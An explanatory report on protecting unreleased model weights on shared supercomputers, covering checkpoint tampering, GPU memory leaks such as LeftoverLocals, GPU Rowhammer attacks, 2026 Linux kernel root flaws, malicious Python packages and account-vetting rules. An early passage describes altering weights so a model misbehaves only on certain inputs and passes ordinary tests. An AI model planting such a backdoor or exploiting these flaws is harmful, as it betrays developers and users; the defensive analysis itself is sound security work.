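Making a finished checkpoint read-only does not fully protect it, because on Linux anyone who can write to its directory can normally delete the file and put another with the same name in its place. The team therefore also has to remove the group's write permission from the directory. This stops accidents and intruders using another member's account, but not root or a thief who has the owner's key, since the owner can restore the permission.

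One danger of an altered checkpoint is that it can run malicious code. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, traditionally saves checkpoints in a format that can contain instructions that run when someone loads the file. An intruder with access to one project could use this to take over the accounts of everyone who loads the checkpoint, including colleagues on other supercomputers. Recent versions of PyTorch block such instructions by default, but users can turn this protection off, and older training code may require them to. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only numbers and their descriptions.

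The intruder may instead change the weights so that the model behaves differently on certain inputs. This takes more skill, and a safer file format does not prevent it. Ordinary tests may also miss the change, because the model can perform normally on everything else. Months of further training might weaken a change made to an early checkpoint, but the team publishes the final weights as they are, which makes them a more attractive target. Before release, the team should compare their hash with the one that the training job recorded on a separate machine.

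## Data left in GPU memory between jobs: the LeftoverLocals flaw

During training, a model's weights are in GPU memory as well as on disk. If nothing clears that memory, another program on the same GPU may be able to read what the training job left there. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw of this kind, LeftoverLocals, in GPUs from several makers, including AMD, which made the GPUs that LUMI uses for training.

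### Registers, local memory and main memory

A GPU contains many compute units, small processors that work in parallel. LUMI's GPU, the MI250X, combines two chips, which the scheduler treats as separate GPUs. Each chip has 110 usable compute units and three kinds of memory that could hold leftover data. The table below gives the memory sizes, derived from the specifications in LUMI's *GPU nodes*, and its last column compares them with the 140 gigabytes of weights in a model like Poro 2 70B.

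| Memory | What it holds | Size on one chip | Compared with 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Numbers in use at that moment | 58 MB | 0.04% |
| Local memory | Small blocks of data that one compute unit is working on | 7 MB | 0.005% |
| Main memory | Weights, training data and everything else the job has loaded | 64 GB | 46% |

A training job runs a long series of short GPU programs, each of which might multiply two matrices. Programmers rarely clear registers or local memory at the end of each one, because it takes time and has no benefit when the next program belongs to the same user. When the GPU passes to someone else, the hardware or the driver (the software that controls the GPU) should clear the registers and local memory. The driver should also wipe main memory before another user's program receives it.

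GPU makers have not always followed this division of work. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) notes that no common security specification covers how GPUs must handle sensitive data. Vulkan, a widely used programming standard, does forbid GPUs from breaking an operating system's guarantees about which programs can see each other's memory, but several makers' products broke those guarantees.

### What Trail of Bits recovered

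The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers with two programs. One filled local memory with known values, and the other read local memory without writing to it first. On devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, the second program found the first one's values. Google later found the same flaw in some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were not affected, and the Intel GPU returned only zeros. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-4969.

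The attacker needed only permission to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. The attack worked on Linux servers with several users, even when each user's software ran in its own container. The victim would be unlikely to notice, because GPUs do not log such reads.

Trail of Bits then used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chat with a 7-billion-parameter language model running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card. Each GPU program leaked about 5.5 megabytes, which added up to about 181 megabytes per question.

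About 80 megabytes of the leaked data came from the model's weights. This was less than 2% of the weights, but the researchers considered it enough to recognise a model that anyone can download. They then captured the input to the model's last layer, which is only about 4 kilobytes and fits entirely in local memory. From this input and the published weights, they could calculate each word of the answer. The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing and wrong words, but was easy to follow.

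To simplify the demonstration, the researchers replaced one of the chat program's calculation routines with their own, which kept the whole input in local memory. They describe this as normal practice in optimised software, but attacking the original program would have taken more work.

The method suits eavesdropping better than model theft because the attacker must already have the weights, which is not the case for an unreleased model. Reading local memory for longer would not necessarily recover the missing data, because the memory holds only the last blocks that each calculation used, and these are probably much the same every time.

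### AMD's fix and LUMI's driver

Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, Qualcomm released a patch for some devices, and Imagination corrected its driver software in December 2023. AMD began releasing a fix in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes it as a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on a GPU and clears data between them. Administrators have to switch the mode on, and AMD warns that it can reduce performance.

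*AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, says that in this mode processes take turns on the GPU, and a small cleaning program erases the local memory and registers between them. An earlier open-source driver for AMD GPUs also erased local memory, but as a separate step, and Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker's program could run just before the memory was erased.

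The same mode also fixes a related flaw that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin found in GPU registers, according to AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*. A third flaw could have been worse for model weights, because it left other programs' data readable in main memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* lists the MI250 and AMD's other recent data-centre accelerators as unaffected.

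LUMI may not have the fix for LeftoverLocals. For the MI250, AMD says the fix requires version 6.3.1 of ROCm, its software for computing on GPUs. AMD does not list LUMI's MI250X separately. LUMI's standard ROCm version was 6.0.3 until January 2026, when it moved to 6.3.4. However, LUMI's *Changes after the update of January 2026* (2026) gives the driver version as 6.3.60300, which seems to correspond to ROCm 6.3.0, one release too early. Even if the driver includes the fix, it is not public whether LUMI's administrators have turned it on.

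LUMI's operators cannot install each new driver as soon as AMD releases it. The library that passes data between nodes has to work with the driver, the operating system and the network software, so changing one component may mean changing the others. After the January update, the operators put all waiting GPU jobs on hold because they expected many to fail.

### Sharing a GPU, sharing a node, or following on

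LUMI's scheduler settings protect a large training run from LeftoverLocals even without AMD's fix. According to LUMI's *Slurm partitions*, jobs in the main GPU queue, standard-g, get exclusive use of whole nodes. A single job can use up to 1,024 nodes, which together have 8,192 of the MI250X's chips. The Trail of Bits demonstration required the attacker to run a program while the victim's was running, which an attacker cannot do on these nodes during the training job.

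Users can request part of a node in the small-g queue, for small jobs, and the dev-g queue, for debugging, and other people's jobs may run on the rest. Two such jobs would normally get different chips, each with its own registers, local memory and main memory. They stay separate only if the node's operating system stops each job from opening the other's chips. A team testing an unreleased model on one or two GPUs can avoid relying on this protection by requesting a whole node, but LUMI then charges the team for all eight chips.

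Jobs on neighbouring GPUs can also leak information through the links between them. *NVBleed* (2025) describes experiments with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. By observing delays and performance counters, the researchers could tell which application another user was running and which 3D character it was drawing. They could identify the characters even when the two users were in separate virtual machines. In a side-channel attack like this, the attacker infers information from the hardware's behaviour without reading the data itself. The attack might reveal that a neighbour is training a model, but the researchers did not recover any weights.

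Even with whole-node allocation, another user's job can start on a node soon after a training job ends. If nothing has cleared the GPUs, the new job might read what the last program on each chip left in local memory. For a job on 1,024 nodes, that could add up to almost 60 gigabytes. This would be a single snapshot, and much of it would probably be intermediate results or repeated copies of the same weights, since large training runs keep many synchronized copies of the model. The attacker would also have to get the same nodes before any other program overwrote the data.

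Centres have several ways to clear a node between users:

- Slurm can run a script on each node before and after every job. Centres commonly use such scripts to end leftover processes and delete temporary files. With a suitable AMD driver, the script could also start the cleaning program, which administrators can do without turning on the full isolation mode.
- A GPU reset discards the programs and memory allocations on the GPU. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that which processes it affects depends on the driver and the machine. A reset is therefore easy between two whole-node jobs but might crash a neighbour's job on a shared node.
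- Rebooting the node is more thorough than a reset but takes it out of service for longer.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs offer another form of separation, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into several smaller ones, each with its own share of the compute units and memory. MIG is useful for courses and small experiments, but it doesn't help large training runs, which need whole GPUs.

According to NVIDIA, LeftoverLocals does not affect the NVIDIA GPUs in MareNostrum 5, JUPITER, Alps, Leonardo and ABCI. Trail of Bits suggests this may be because researchers had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's products years earlier. Since 2025, however, a University of Toronto group has found another way to attack the memory of some NVIDIA GPUs.

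### Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in long rows of cells. If a program activates one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This flaw, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data they have no permission to write. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

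In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such bit flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. They caused only eight flips, but used them to reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, aimed bit flips at the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. Corrupting an entry in their own program's table let them read and write all of the GPU's memory. They then copied the weights of 7-billion-parameter models, about 16 gigabytes each, from a GPU they shared with the program running each model. Each copy took about a minute and a half. They also gained root access to the GPU's host computer.

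Both attacks required error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in each small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, but it uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that error correction was not enough. They hammered the rows next to their target harder than the decoy rows used to divert the memory's built-in protection. This caused many more bit flips, and two or three sometimes fell in the same block.

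| Attack | Cards | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | 16 flips per gigabyte |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | 45 flips per gigabyte, all GPU memory readable, root access |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | About 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | On | About one GPU crash an hour, root access |

With error correction on, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable bits without crashing the card, and then less than two minutes to gain control of its memory. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Four days later, OSG (2026), an American consortium for shared research computing, sent guidance to its security contacts.

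These results do not carry over directly to the main training machines. All the vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the GPUs that LUMI, MareNostrum 5, JUPITER, Alps, Leonardo and ABCI use for training have high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on NVIDIA GPUs with HBM and got no bit flips.

That is reassuring, but it does not prove HBM is safe. In its earlier Rowhammer notice, NVIDIA indicated that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including Hopper, which MareNostrum 5, JUPITER, Alps and ABCI use. On the A6000, GPUThor also caused about 7,000 times as many bit flips as the first attack had little more than a year earlier. *GPUBreach* lists as unknown whether its attack would work on a GPU divided by MIG.

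### Compared with copying a checkpoint

GPUBreach is the only one of these attacks that recovered a model's weights in bulk, and it was fast, at about 1.4 gigabits per second. But the models fitted on one GPU, which the attacker shared. The weights and optimizer state of a model with 70 billion parameters would fill at least 16 of LUMI's chips, and a training run would normally use many more. The attacker would have to share a GPU with each part of the model and then fit the parts together. Whole-node allocation rules out this sharing while the run is in progress.

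A thief with a team member's login can copy the complete weights from the file system, so they would have little reason to collect fragments from GPU memory, even where LeftoverLocals still works.

The root access that GPUBreach and GPUThor provide is more dangerous because the attacker does not need to share a node with the victim's job. They can attack a GPU on a node that the scheduler has assigned to them. As with root access gained any other way, they may then be able to read other projects' checkpoints on the parallel file system.

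On LUMI, such an attack is most likely on the small group of visualisation nodes, rather than on the training nodes. The visualisation nodes have NVIDIA A40 cards, which use GDDR6 memory and are from the same generation as the four cards that GPUThor successfully attacked. The Toronto group did not report testing the A40, so it may resist the attack. LUMI forbids ordinary computing on these nodes and can suspend accounts for repeated abuse, but this would hardly deter someone using a stolen account.

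## Kernel flaws of 2026 and software that users install themselves

A user with an ordinary account can also gain root access through a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what files each program may open. Between late April and late July 2026, researchers disclosed so many of these flaws that several centres had to close their machines more than once.

Research centres exist to run outside users' code, which most organisations try to keep off their servers. Users compile their own programs, download other people's, and run both alongside everyone else's jobs. Only the kernel stops a program in one account from reading another project's checkpoints. A kernel flaw that requires an account on the machine is therefore more serious on a supercomputer, where thousands of people have accounts and attackers may have stolen credentials for some of them, than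 on a laptop with one owner.

### Copy Fail

The best known of these flaws is Copy Fail, which the security company Theori (2026) disclosed on 29 April. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory so that it does not have to read the disk each time. Copy Fail let any user change the in-memory copy of a file they were only allowed to read. By changing the copy of a program that runs with root privileges, a user could take over the machine.

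According to Theori, an attacker needed 732 bytes of code to gain root access on any mainstream version of Linux released since 2017, even from inside a container. The attack leaves the file on disk unchanged, so a later inspection finds nothing wrong. Nobody could agree which flaw had given the intruders root access in 2020, but in spring 2026 a program that provided it was available for anyone to download.

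Theori reported the flaw on 23 March, and kernel developers committed a fix on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Theori's research team, Xint, held back the exploit for a month so that Linux distributors could prepare patches. CERT-EU rated the flaw high in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory for the EU's own institutions published on the day of the disclosure. EGI (2026) rated it critical and gave the research sites it coordinates until 13 May to patch it, switch off the affected part or close the service.

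Many centres acted sooner. By 7 a.m. on 30 April, LUMI had closed its login nodes because of a "local privilege escalation bug" (LUMI's *login nodes and the web interface are in maintenance mode*). The notice does not name the flaw, but the date fits Copy Fail. LUMI let jobs on the compute nodes continue. The operators of TSUBAME4, a university machine in Tokyo, also let jobs continue and offered computing credit to users whose work had suffered (TSUBAME4's *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026)). Hokkaido University kept submitted jobs but ended interactive sessions (Hokkaido University's *Notice of Emergency Supercomputer Maintenance (May 1, 2026)* (2026)).

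Other operators gave the fix priority over running jobs. CINECA stopped every job on Leonardo to restart all its compute nodes, as it told users in *Access restored for Leonardo and DCGP back in production* (2026). Pennsylvania State University did the same on its cluster, according to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026). Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) shows that Norway patched three national machines within a day, with a warning that some jobs might be interrupted.

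| Machine | Logins closed (local time) | Running jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 30 April, until 11:30 | Continued | LUMI |
| Saga, Betzy and Olivia, Norway | 30 April, about midday to 19:42 | Some at risk | Sigma2 |
| TSUBAME4, Tokyo | 30 April, 14:50, to 1 May, 10:00 | Continued | TSUBAME4 |
| Leonardo, Italy | 30 April, reopened by early 1 May without its GPU nodes | All stopped | CINECA |
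| Hokkaido University | 1 May, 09:00 to 11:15 | Batch jobs continued | Hokkaido University |

The Swiss university EPFL had no common policy and left each unit to judge the risk. Its supercomputing group, SCITAS, closed access, searched the logs, checked its installed software and changed passwords and some certificates (*Security Update*, 2026). It found no sign of an intrusion. These checks could have found a back door left behind, but they might have missed the use of Copy Fail itself, because it alters only a copy in memory, which disappears when the node restarts.

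No research centre in the table reported that anyone had used the flaw against it. But Pulsed Media, a commercial company that rents out shared servers, reports in *18 nodes compromised 370 customers affected Copy Fail or Dirty Frag* that several of its customers downloaded the public exploits and ran them. The company advised everyone on the affected servers to treat their data and credentials as exposed. It found the culprits by auditing its customers one by one, which would be a lot of work at a centre with thousands of users.

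### Switching things off

On 7 May, somebody published exploits for the next flaw, Dirty Frag, which resembled Copy Fail but used other parts of the kernel. No patch existed, and according to OSG's *ZERODAY Important Linux Dirty Frag, CopyFail2 Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerabilities* (2026), kernel developers seem to have learned of the flaw at the same time as the public.

Administrators can often protect a machine without a patch by switching off the faulty part of the kernel. When a related flaw called Fragnesia followed on 13 May, EGI recommended blocking three networking modules. This took a few commands and no restart, and EGI did not expect it to affect anything vital.

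ABCI's *Status of Vulnerability Mitigations* (2026) shows how much a centre gains by leaving out components it doesn't need. It lists seven flaws in the kernel or closely tied to it, only two of which required new measures. ABCI had apparently been protected against Copy Fail since its current machine opened. Three other flaws relied on components that it had never enabled or installed, and its measure against Dirty Frag also covered Fragnesia.

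One of those two was a flaw disclosed on 15 May. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, explains in *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* (2026) that the flaw let an ordinary user read files that a privileged program still had open as it exited. Public exploits used it to obtain hashed passwords and the private keys a server uses to prove its identity. Canonical warns that these keys can allow impersonation where machines accept logins based on another machine's identity. It calls this setup uncommon, but some clusters use it between their own nodes.

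The exploit depended on ptrace, a function that lets one program inspect another while it runs. Debuggers use it to help programmers find why a program has crashed or stalled. ABCI blocked ptrace for ordinary users on 16 May. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Solid State Physics (ISSP) did the same on 19 May and restored some debugging functions on 22 May, according to its *Suspension of Certain Debugging Functions Due to Security Measures* (2026).

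On 25 May, Hokkaido University announced that two common debugging tools, gdb and strace, and three Intel analysis tools were unavailable until further notice. The university's *Regarding Temporary Restrictions on Certain Functions Due to Supercomputer Vulnerability Mitigation* (2026) does not identify the flaw, but the tools and the timing suggest that it involves ptrace.

Singapore's national centre, NSCC, found that the block affected more than debugging. Its *MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* (2026) warned that some jobs would have hung because their processes also used the blocked functions to pass data within a node. NSCC changed its default settings to prevent this, which may have reduced speed slightly. The block did not affect NCCL, the NVIDIA library that training jobs commonly use to exchange data between GPUs. Teams could therefore keep training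 models, but would have had more trouble finding out why a run had stalled.

If administrators cannot switch off the faulty part, they may have to shut down the whole machine. Hamburg University of Technology shut down its cluster on 11 May, after what it called the third serious flaw of this kind in three weeks, and waited until 18 May for an update (TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026)).

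### Why patches wait for jobs

A new kernel normally takes effect only when a node restarts, which ends every job on it. Many centres therefore "drain" their nodes, letting running jobs finish but starting no new ones. If a centre allows jobs to last a week, draining can take a week, and nodes that finish early stand idle in the meantime.

LUMI kept users out from Monday 6 July to Thursday 9 July to fix earlier flaws. Another critical flaw became public that Thursday evening. LUMI then drained its compute nodes over the weekend, according to its *Security maintenance on compute nodes*.

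A centre can avoid the idle time with a rolling reboot, in which each node restarts when its own job ends and then takes new work, but this leaves the machine partly unpatched for longer. Six days into one such reboot at the Ohio Supercomputer Center, 29 nodes were still waiting, according to its *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026). The centre did not begin its reboot for a ptrace flaw until 7 July, and 171 nodes were still waiting two days later (Ohio Supercomputer Center, *Rolling Reboot of all three HPC clusters beginning July 7*). If this was the flaw of 15 May, the centre waited more than seven weeks to begin, though it had apparently restricted debuggers in the meantime.

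Closing the login nodes before a patch is installed reduces the risk but does not remove it. In July, LUMI kept users out but let queued jobs start as usual. VUB-HPC (2026), the supercomputing service of a university in Brussels, did the same when it closed access to its machines over the first weekend of the month. An intruder with a job already in the queue could have run an exploit on an unpatched compute node without logging in again.

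Large training runs are among the easier jobs to interrupt, because a team that saves checkpoints as often as the Apertus team did loses little work. Week-long programs that cannot save their progress are harder to interrupt. A centre could immediately restart the nodes running jobs that save checkpoints often and drain only the rest, but it would need to know which jobs do so.

Other software can also delay a patch. At Hamburg, kernel updates were ready for testing on 8 July, but the cluster also needed an overdue update to Lustre, and its last nodes did not return until 20 July, according to TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026). NHR@FAU in Erlangen was quicker. It took all its systems offline, built its own patched kernel for some of them by the next morning, and reopened the first cluster that afternoon (NHR@FAU, 2026).

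Some fixes need no restart. CINECA closed the login nodes of Leonardo and its other clusters on 22 July because of a flaw it did not name (CINECA's *Temporary suspension of access to Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW login nodes* (2026)). A day later, CINECA's *Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW back in production* (2026) reported that staff had fixed every cluster without rebooting or affecting running jobs.

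The scheduler needs patches as well. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026) warned Slurm users in February about a flaw in MUNGE, the program that most Slurm installations use to confirm who submitted a job. Wickberg advised treating it like a flaw that gives any local user root access.

When developers announce a fix in advance, centres can drain their machines in time. On 24 August, UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) told users of the university's clusters that a fix for undisclosed Slurm flaws was due nine days later. The scheduler would hold back any job that could not finish before then. Nine days' notice lets even week-long jobs finish, provided nobody else discovers or leaks the flaws first.

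### Less time to prepare

AI tools are making such notice harder to rely on. Copy Fail had gone unnoticed for nine years, and Theori's press release credits an AI tool with finding it in an hour. By Xint's account, however, its researcher Taeyang Lee first suspected that this part of the kernel might contain a neglected type of flaw, and the tool then searched all the kernel's cryptographic code in about an hour. AI tools also miss flaws. One overlooked Bad Epoll, a root flaw that a human researcher found, according to *Bad Epoll Flaw Gives Attackers Root Access on Linux and Android* (Paganini, 2026).

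But an attacker can have an idea and run a tool as well as a security company can. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published fix. The fix for Copy Fail was in the public kernel code for four weeks before the announcement, and someone who recognised its importance could have worked out the flaw from it.

Warnings have become more frequent. EGI numbered its 30 April advisory on Copy Fail as the twelfth of 2026 and its 23 July advisory on a flaw in the XFS file system as the thirty-fourth. That is 12 advisories in the first four months and 22 in the next three, although not all of them concern the kernel. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) has nine entries from Copy Fail to early July, all with public exploits. The university lists Copy Fail and Bad Epoll as in active use by attackers.

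Most kernel flaws are much less serious. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, assessed all 481 flaws added to the public catalogue in a little over three weeks and concluded that in general none called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups. Administrators of shared supercomputers, which are unusual set-ups, still have to work out which of those few apply to them.

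EGI's deadlines have shortened too. It gave sites nearly two weeks to deal with Copy Fail, but only about one week each for Fragnesia and the XFS flaw. It can suspend sites that do not respond. A centre that runs week-long jobs can hardly drain its machine within a week, so it has to switch off some functionality or stop users' work.

### Lengau, a machine from 2016

Makers may no longer release patches for an old machine. At the end of May 2026, intruders got into parts of Lengau, a South African supercomputer unveiled in 2016, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the science minister, Blade Nzimande, blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system" in a written reply to parliament. Some components were ageing, hard to change or no longer fully supported by their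 makers.

The breach came a month after Copy Fail, but no public evidence connects the two. A machine of that age may run a kernel from before 2017, too old to contain Copy Fail. The problem for its operators is flaws that researchers find after the software's maker has stopped issuing fixes. RIKEN could correct the settings that let intruders into Fugaku, but the owner of an unsupported component has to replace it, isolate it or accept the risk.

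The Centre for High Performance Computing, which runs Lengau, is part of the CSIR, a state research council. According to Nzimande, the remedy includes stronger access controls, closer management of administrator accounts, better separation of networks, faster patching and monitoring for unusual computing jobs. Security specialists from another part of the CSIR helped investigate, and the measures will also be independently reviewed. Mzekandaba's report does not mention a plan to replace the unsupported components or say whether the intruders read users' files, which they could have done if they had root access.

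### Packages, containers and model files

Attackers do not need an account on a supercomputer if they can get malicious code into software that its users install. Researchers who train models usually install Python packages with pip or conda, programs that download a package and everything it depends on from public collections. Any malicious code in these downloads runs with the user's permissions, so it can read and often change the project's checkpoints. If the kernel has an unpatched flaw, the code may also be able to gain root access and reach every other project.

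LUMI advises against installing packages directly, but mainly because thousands of small files strain its Lustre file system. Open Web Index's *Tutorial 14*, which shows how to adapt a Meta language model to Finnish on LUMI, has users build containers instead. This reduces the load on the file system, but the containers' contents still come from outside, in this case from a public conda collection and two additional package indexes. The tutorial fixes the version of Python but not the versions of the project's own two packages, so users get the newest versions available when they build the container.

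A well-known compromise of this kind affected PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, Python's main public index, and pip installed that one instead. For five days, everyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux got the malicious package. It collected system information, the contents of the user's .ssh folder and up to 1,000 other files from the home directory.

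On a supercomputer, torchtriton would have taken a researcher's SSH keys, and probably any access tokens in small configuration files. It skipped large files and did not search project storage, so the checkpoints would have been safe until someone used the keys. The Open Web Index tutorial uses the same pip option for additional indexes that allowed the mix-up. Developers can prevent such mix-ups by also registering their package names on PyPI.

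In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many companies. Code in one version ran whenever Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. It searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked the package within hours. A training job starts Python on every node it uses, so if a team had installed that version in its training container, the malicious code would have run on all of them.

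Model files in PyTorch's traditional format can also run malicious code when a user loads them. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face. Loading either one would have opened a connection to an outside computer and given its owner a command line in the victim's account. An unusual form of compression hid the files from Hugging Face's scanner, though they looked more like a test than a real attack. This method threatens unreleased weights more than automatic key theft does, because a person can look through the project's storage and pick out the best checkpoint. Teams that train national models often load other people's models, for instance to compare results.

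### Curated software and other defences

Many centres install common software for their users with EasyBuild or Spack, which build each program from a written recipe. The recipe normally records the version and a hash of the source code, so the build fails if someone has swapped the file. EESSI, a European project, distributes a ready-built collection that works on many different machines. These collections suit established scientific programs, but AI libraries change so quickly that teams often add newer packages from PyPI, which bypass review. A hash also cannot help if the code was already malicious when someone wrote the recipe.

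A package mirror is a local copy of a public package index. If the centre delays new releases on its mirror by a week, other people have time to discover the malicious ones. This delay would have kept out both torchtriton and the malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also hold back urgent security fixes, so staff need a way to let those through early. For a team that trains models, a delayed mirror is probably the best protection for the effort. A team can get much of the same benefit without the centre by pinning the exact version and hash of every package it uses.

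A container's signature proves who built it and that nobody has changed it since, so it would reveal that an intruder had replaced the team's container on shared storage. But if the team's build installed a malicious package from PyPI before the container was signed, the container would include the malicious code and its signature would still be valid. NVIDIA's signature on a base image likewise does not cover what a team adds to it.

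The safetensors format removes the danger from weight files but not from packages. It also does not protect against the separate Python code that comes with some models, which the loading software runs if the user agrees.

Blocking outgoing connections, as MareNostrum 5 does, would have stopped all these programs from sending data to their makers. The block has to be complete, because torchtriton disguised its data as lookups of internet addresses, which many firewalls let through. Malicious code could still delete or alter checkpoints. Users of such a machine also have to download packages somewhere else first, so the code may run on their laptops, where it can read the same SSH keys.

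## Who may use the machines: nationality and residence checks

An attacker needs an account to exploit a kernel flaw like Copy Fail, so it matters who gets one. Japanese centres examine each user's residence and foreign ties, and often their nationality. EuroHPC looks mainly at where the applicant's organisation is established, and LUMI relies on users to declare that no sanctions apply to them.

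Both regimes enforce export controls and sanctions, laws that keep goods and knowledge with military uses away from certain countries and people. Lawmakers did not write these laws to protect unreleased model weights.

### Japan's export-control law

Article 25 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act regulates the transfer of sensitive technology to non-residents, even inside Japan. According to the University of Tokyo's *Use of supercomputers by foreign nationals and those residing abroad*, giving someone access to a supercomputer or to manuals reserved for its users counts as such a transfer. A Japanese centre therefore has to check people before opening their accounts, whatever they plan to compute.

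Residence is different from nationality. Under ABCI's user definitions, a foreigner who works at an office in Japan is a resident from the start, while other foreigners, such as students, become residents after six months. A Japanese citizen who has lived abroad for two years is a non-resident.

Before 2022, these controls did not cover a resident who worked for a foreign government. Since 1 May 2022, a transfer to a resident under a non-resident's significant influence has counted as a transfer to the non-resident, the Institute for Molecular Science explains. The rules define three "specific categories" of such residents, which AIST's *Concerning the Submission of a “Written Confirmation of Residency, etc.”* (2023) describes for users of ABCI, the institute's supercomputer:

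- Category 1 covers people with an employment or service contract with a foreign organisation, including a university, and members of its board.
- Category 2 covers people who receive at least 25% of their annual income from a foreign government, or have a promise of it. A student on a state scholarship can fall into this category.
- Category 3 covers people who take specific instructions from a foreign government about their activities in Japan.

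Japanese citizens can also fall into these categories, as Kyoto University's *Rules for Use of Supercomputers for Foreign Nationals* points out. For example, a Japanese professor with a second post at a European university falls into category 1. An employee of a foreign technology company's Tokyo subsidiary may not, because AIST does not count such subsidiaries as foreign organisations.

### What RIKEN and ABCI ask

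Fugaku is by law open to researchers in Japan and overseas, according to RIKEN's *How to Use*. Each user still has to pass an export-control review. RIKEN's *On the Handling of Personal Data for Supercomputer "Fugaku" Users* (2020), last revised in October 2024, lists the information that RIKEN collects:

- nationality, main place of residence, and dates of entering and leaving Japan
- whether the user has lived in Japan for more than six months
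- whether a resident falls into a specific category, and the grounds for that judgement
- anything RIKEN has learned about the user's past conduct that bears on export control
- whether the user, family members living with them, their employer or their research collaborators belong to a military organisation

RIKEN also keeps copies of an identity document, such as a passport, and proof of affiliation, such as an employee card. RIKEN does not explain in these rules how reviewers weigh applicants' answers, for instance whether having a spouse in an allied country's navy would count against an applicant.

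RIKEN's *Regulations for Use of the Supercomputer Fugaku* (2020) allow the centre to refuse an account because of a failed review, past misconduct or a suspected criminal purpose. The centre can also cancel access if someone has made a false statement.

ABCI generally admits only residents, though non-residents can apply with extra paperwork. Since the 2023 fiscal year, every user has had to declare whether they fall into a specific category, according to ABCI's *“Deemed Export” Control*. Users in that category go through the same screening as non-residents.

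The checklist for that screening (ABCI, 2023) has seven statements that the applicant agrees or disagrees with. Most concern weapons. Applicants state, for example, that their employers and funders are not military bodies and are not on the economy ministry's list of organisations suspected of links to weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to use ABCI for any military purpose or for certain nuclear work, including research on fusion. None of the statements concerns past misuse of computers. AIST may postpone the start of a project while it reviews the answers.

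### EuroHPC and LUMI

EuroHPC JU allocates between 35% and 50% of the capacity of the machines it has bought, depending on their size. Researchers can apply if they are established in the EU or in a country associated with its Horizon Europe or Digital Europe programmes, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. British organisations can also apply to use machines that the EU bought with money from an earlier programme, Horizon 2020. These criteria do not include a check on team members' nationality.

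Host countries distribute the remaining time under their own rules. Each country in LUMI's consortium has an allocator, and Jülich runs national calls for the German share of JUPITER. Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects* warns applicants that centres may also restrict who can use their machines under EuroHPC's own calls.

LUMI checks individuals mainly because of sanctions. LUMI (2026) classifies its hardware and computing service as dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. EU sanctions against Russia forbid exporting dual-use goods and "providing access" to them, as Andersson explained in *EU sanctions*, a notice to users of the Swedish supercomputer Berzelius. Giving someone in Russia an account is therefore illegal even though no hardware leaves the EU.

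LUMI's users confirm that they are not on any sanctions list, will not use the machine from a sanctioned country, and have no affiliation with organisations operating in one. Read literally, the last condition would exclude employees of any aid agency or multinational company with an office in a sanctioned country. The project's leader has to ensure that no member is on a sanctions list. In spring 2026, LUMI gave all its users until 12 April to accept these terms or lose access.

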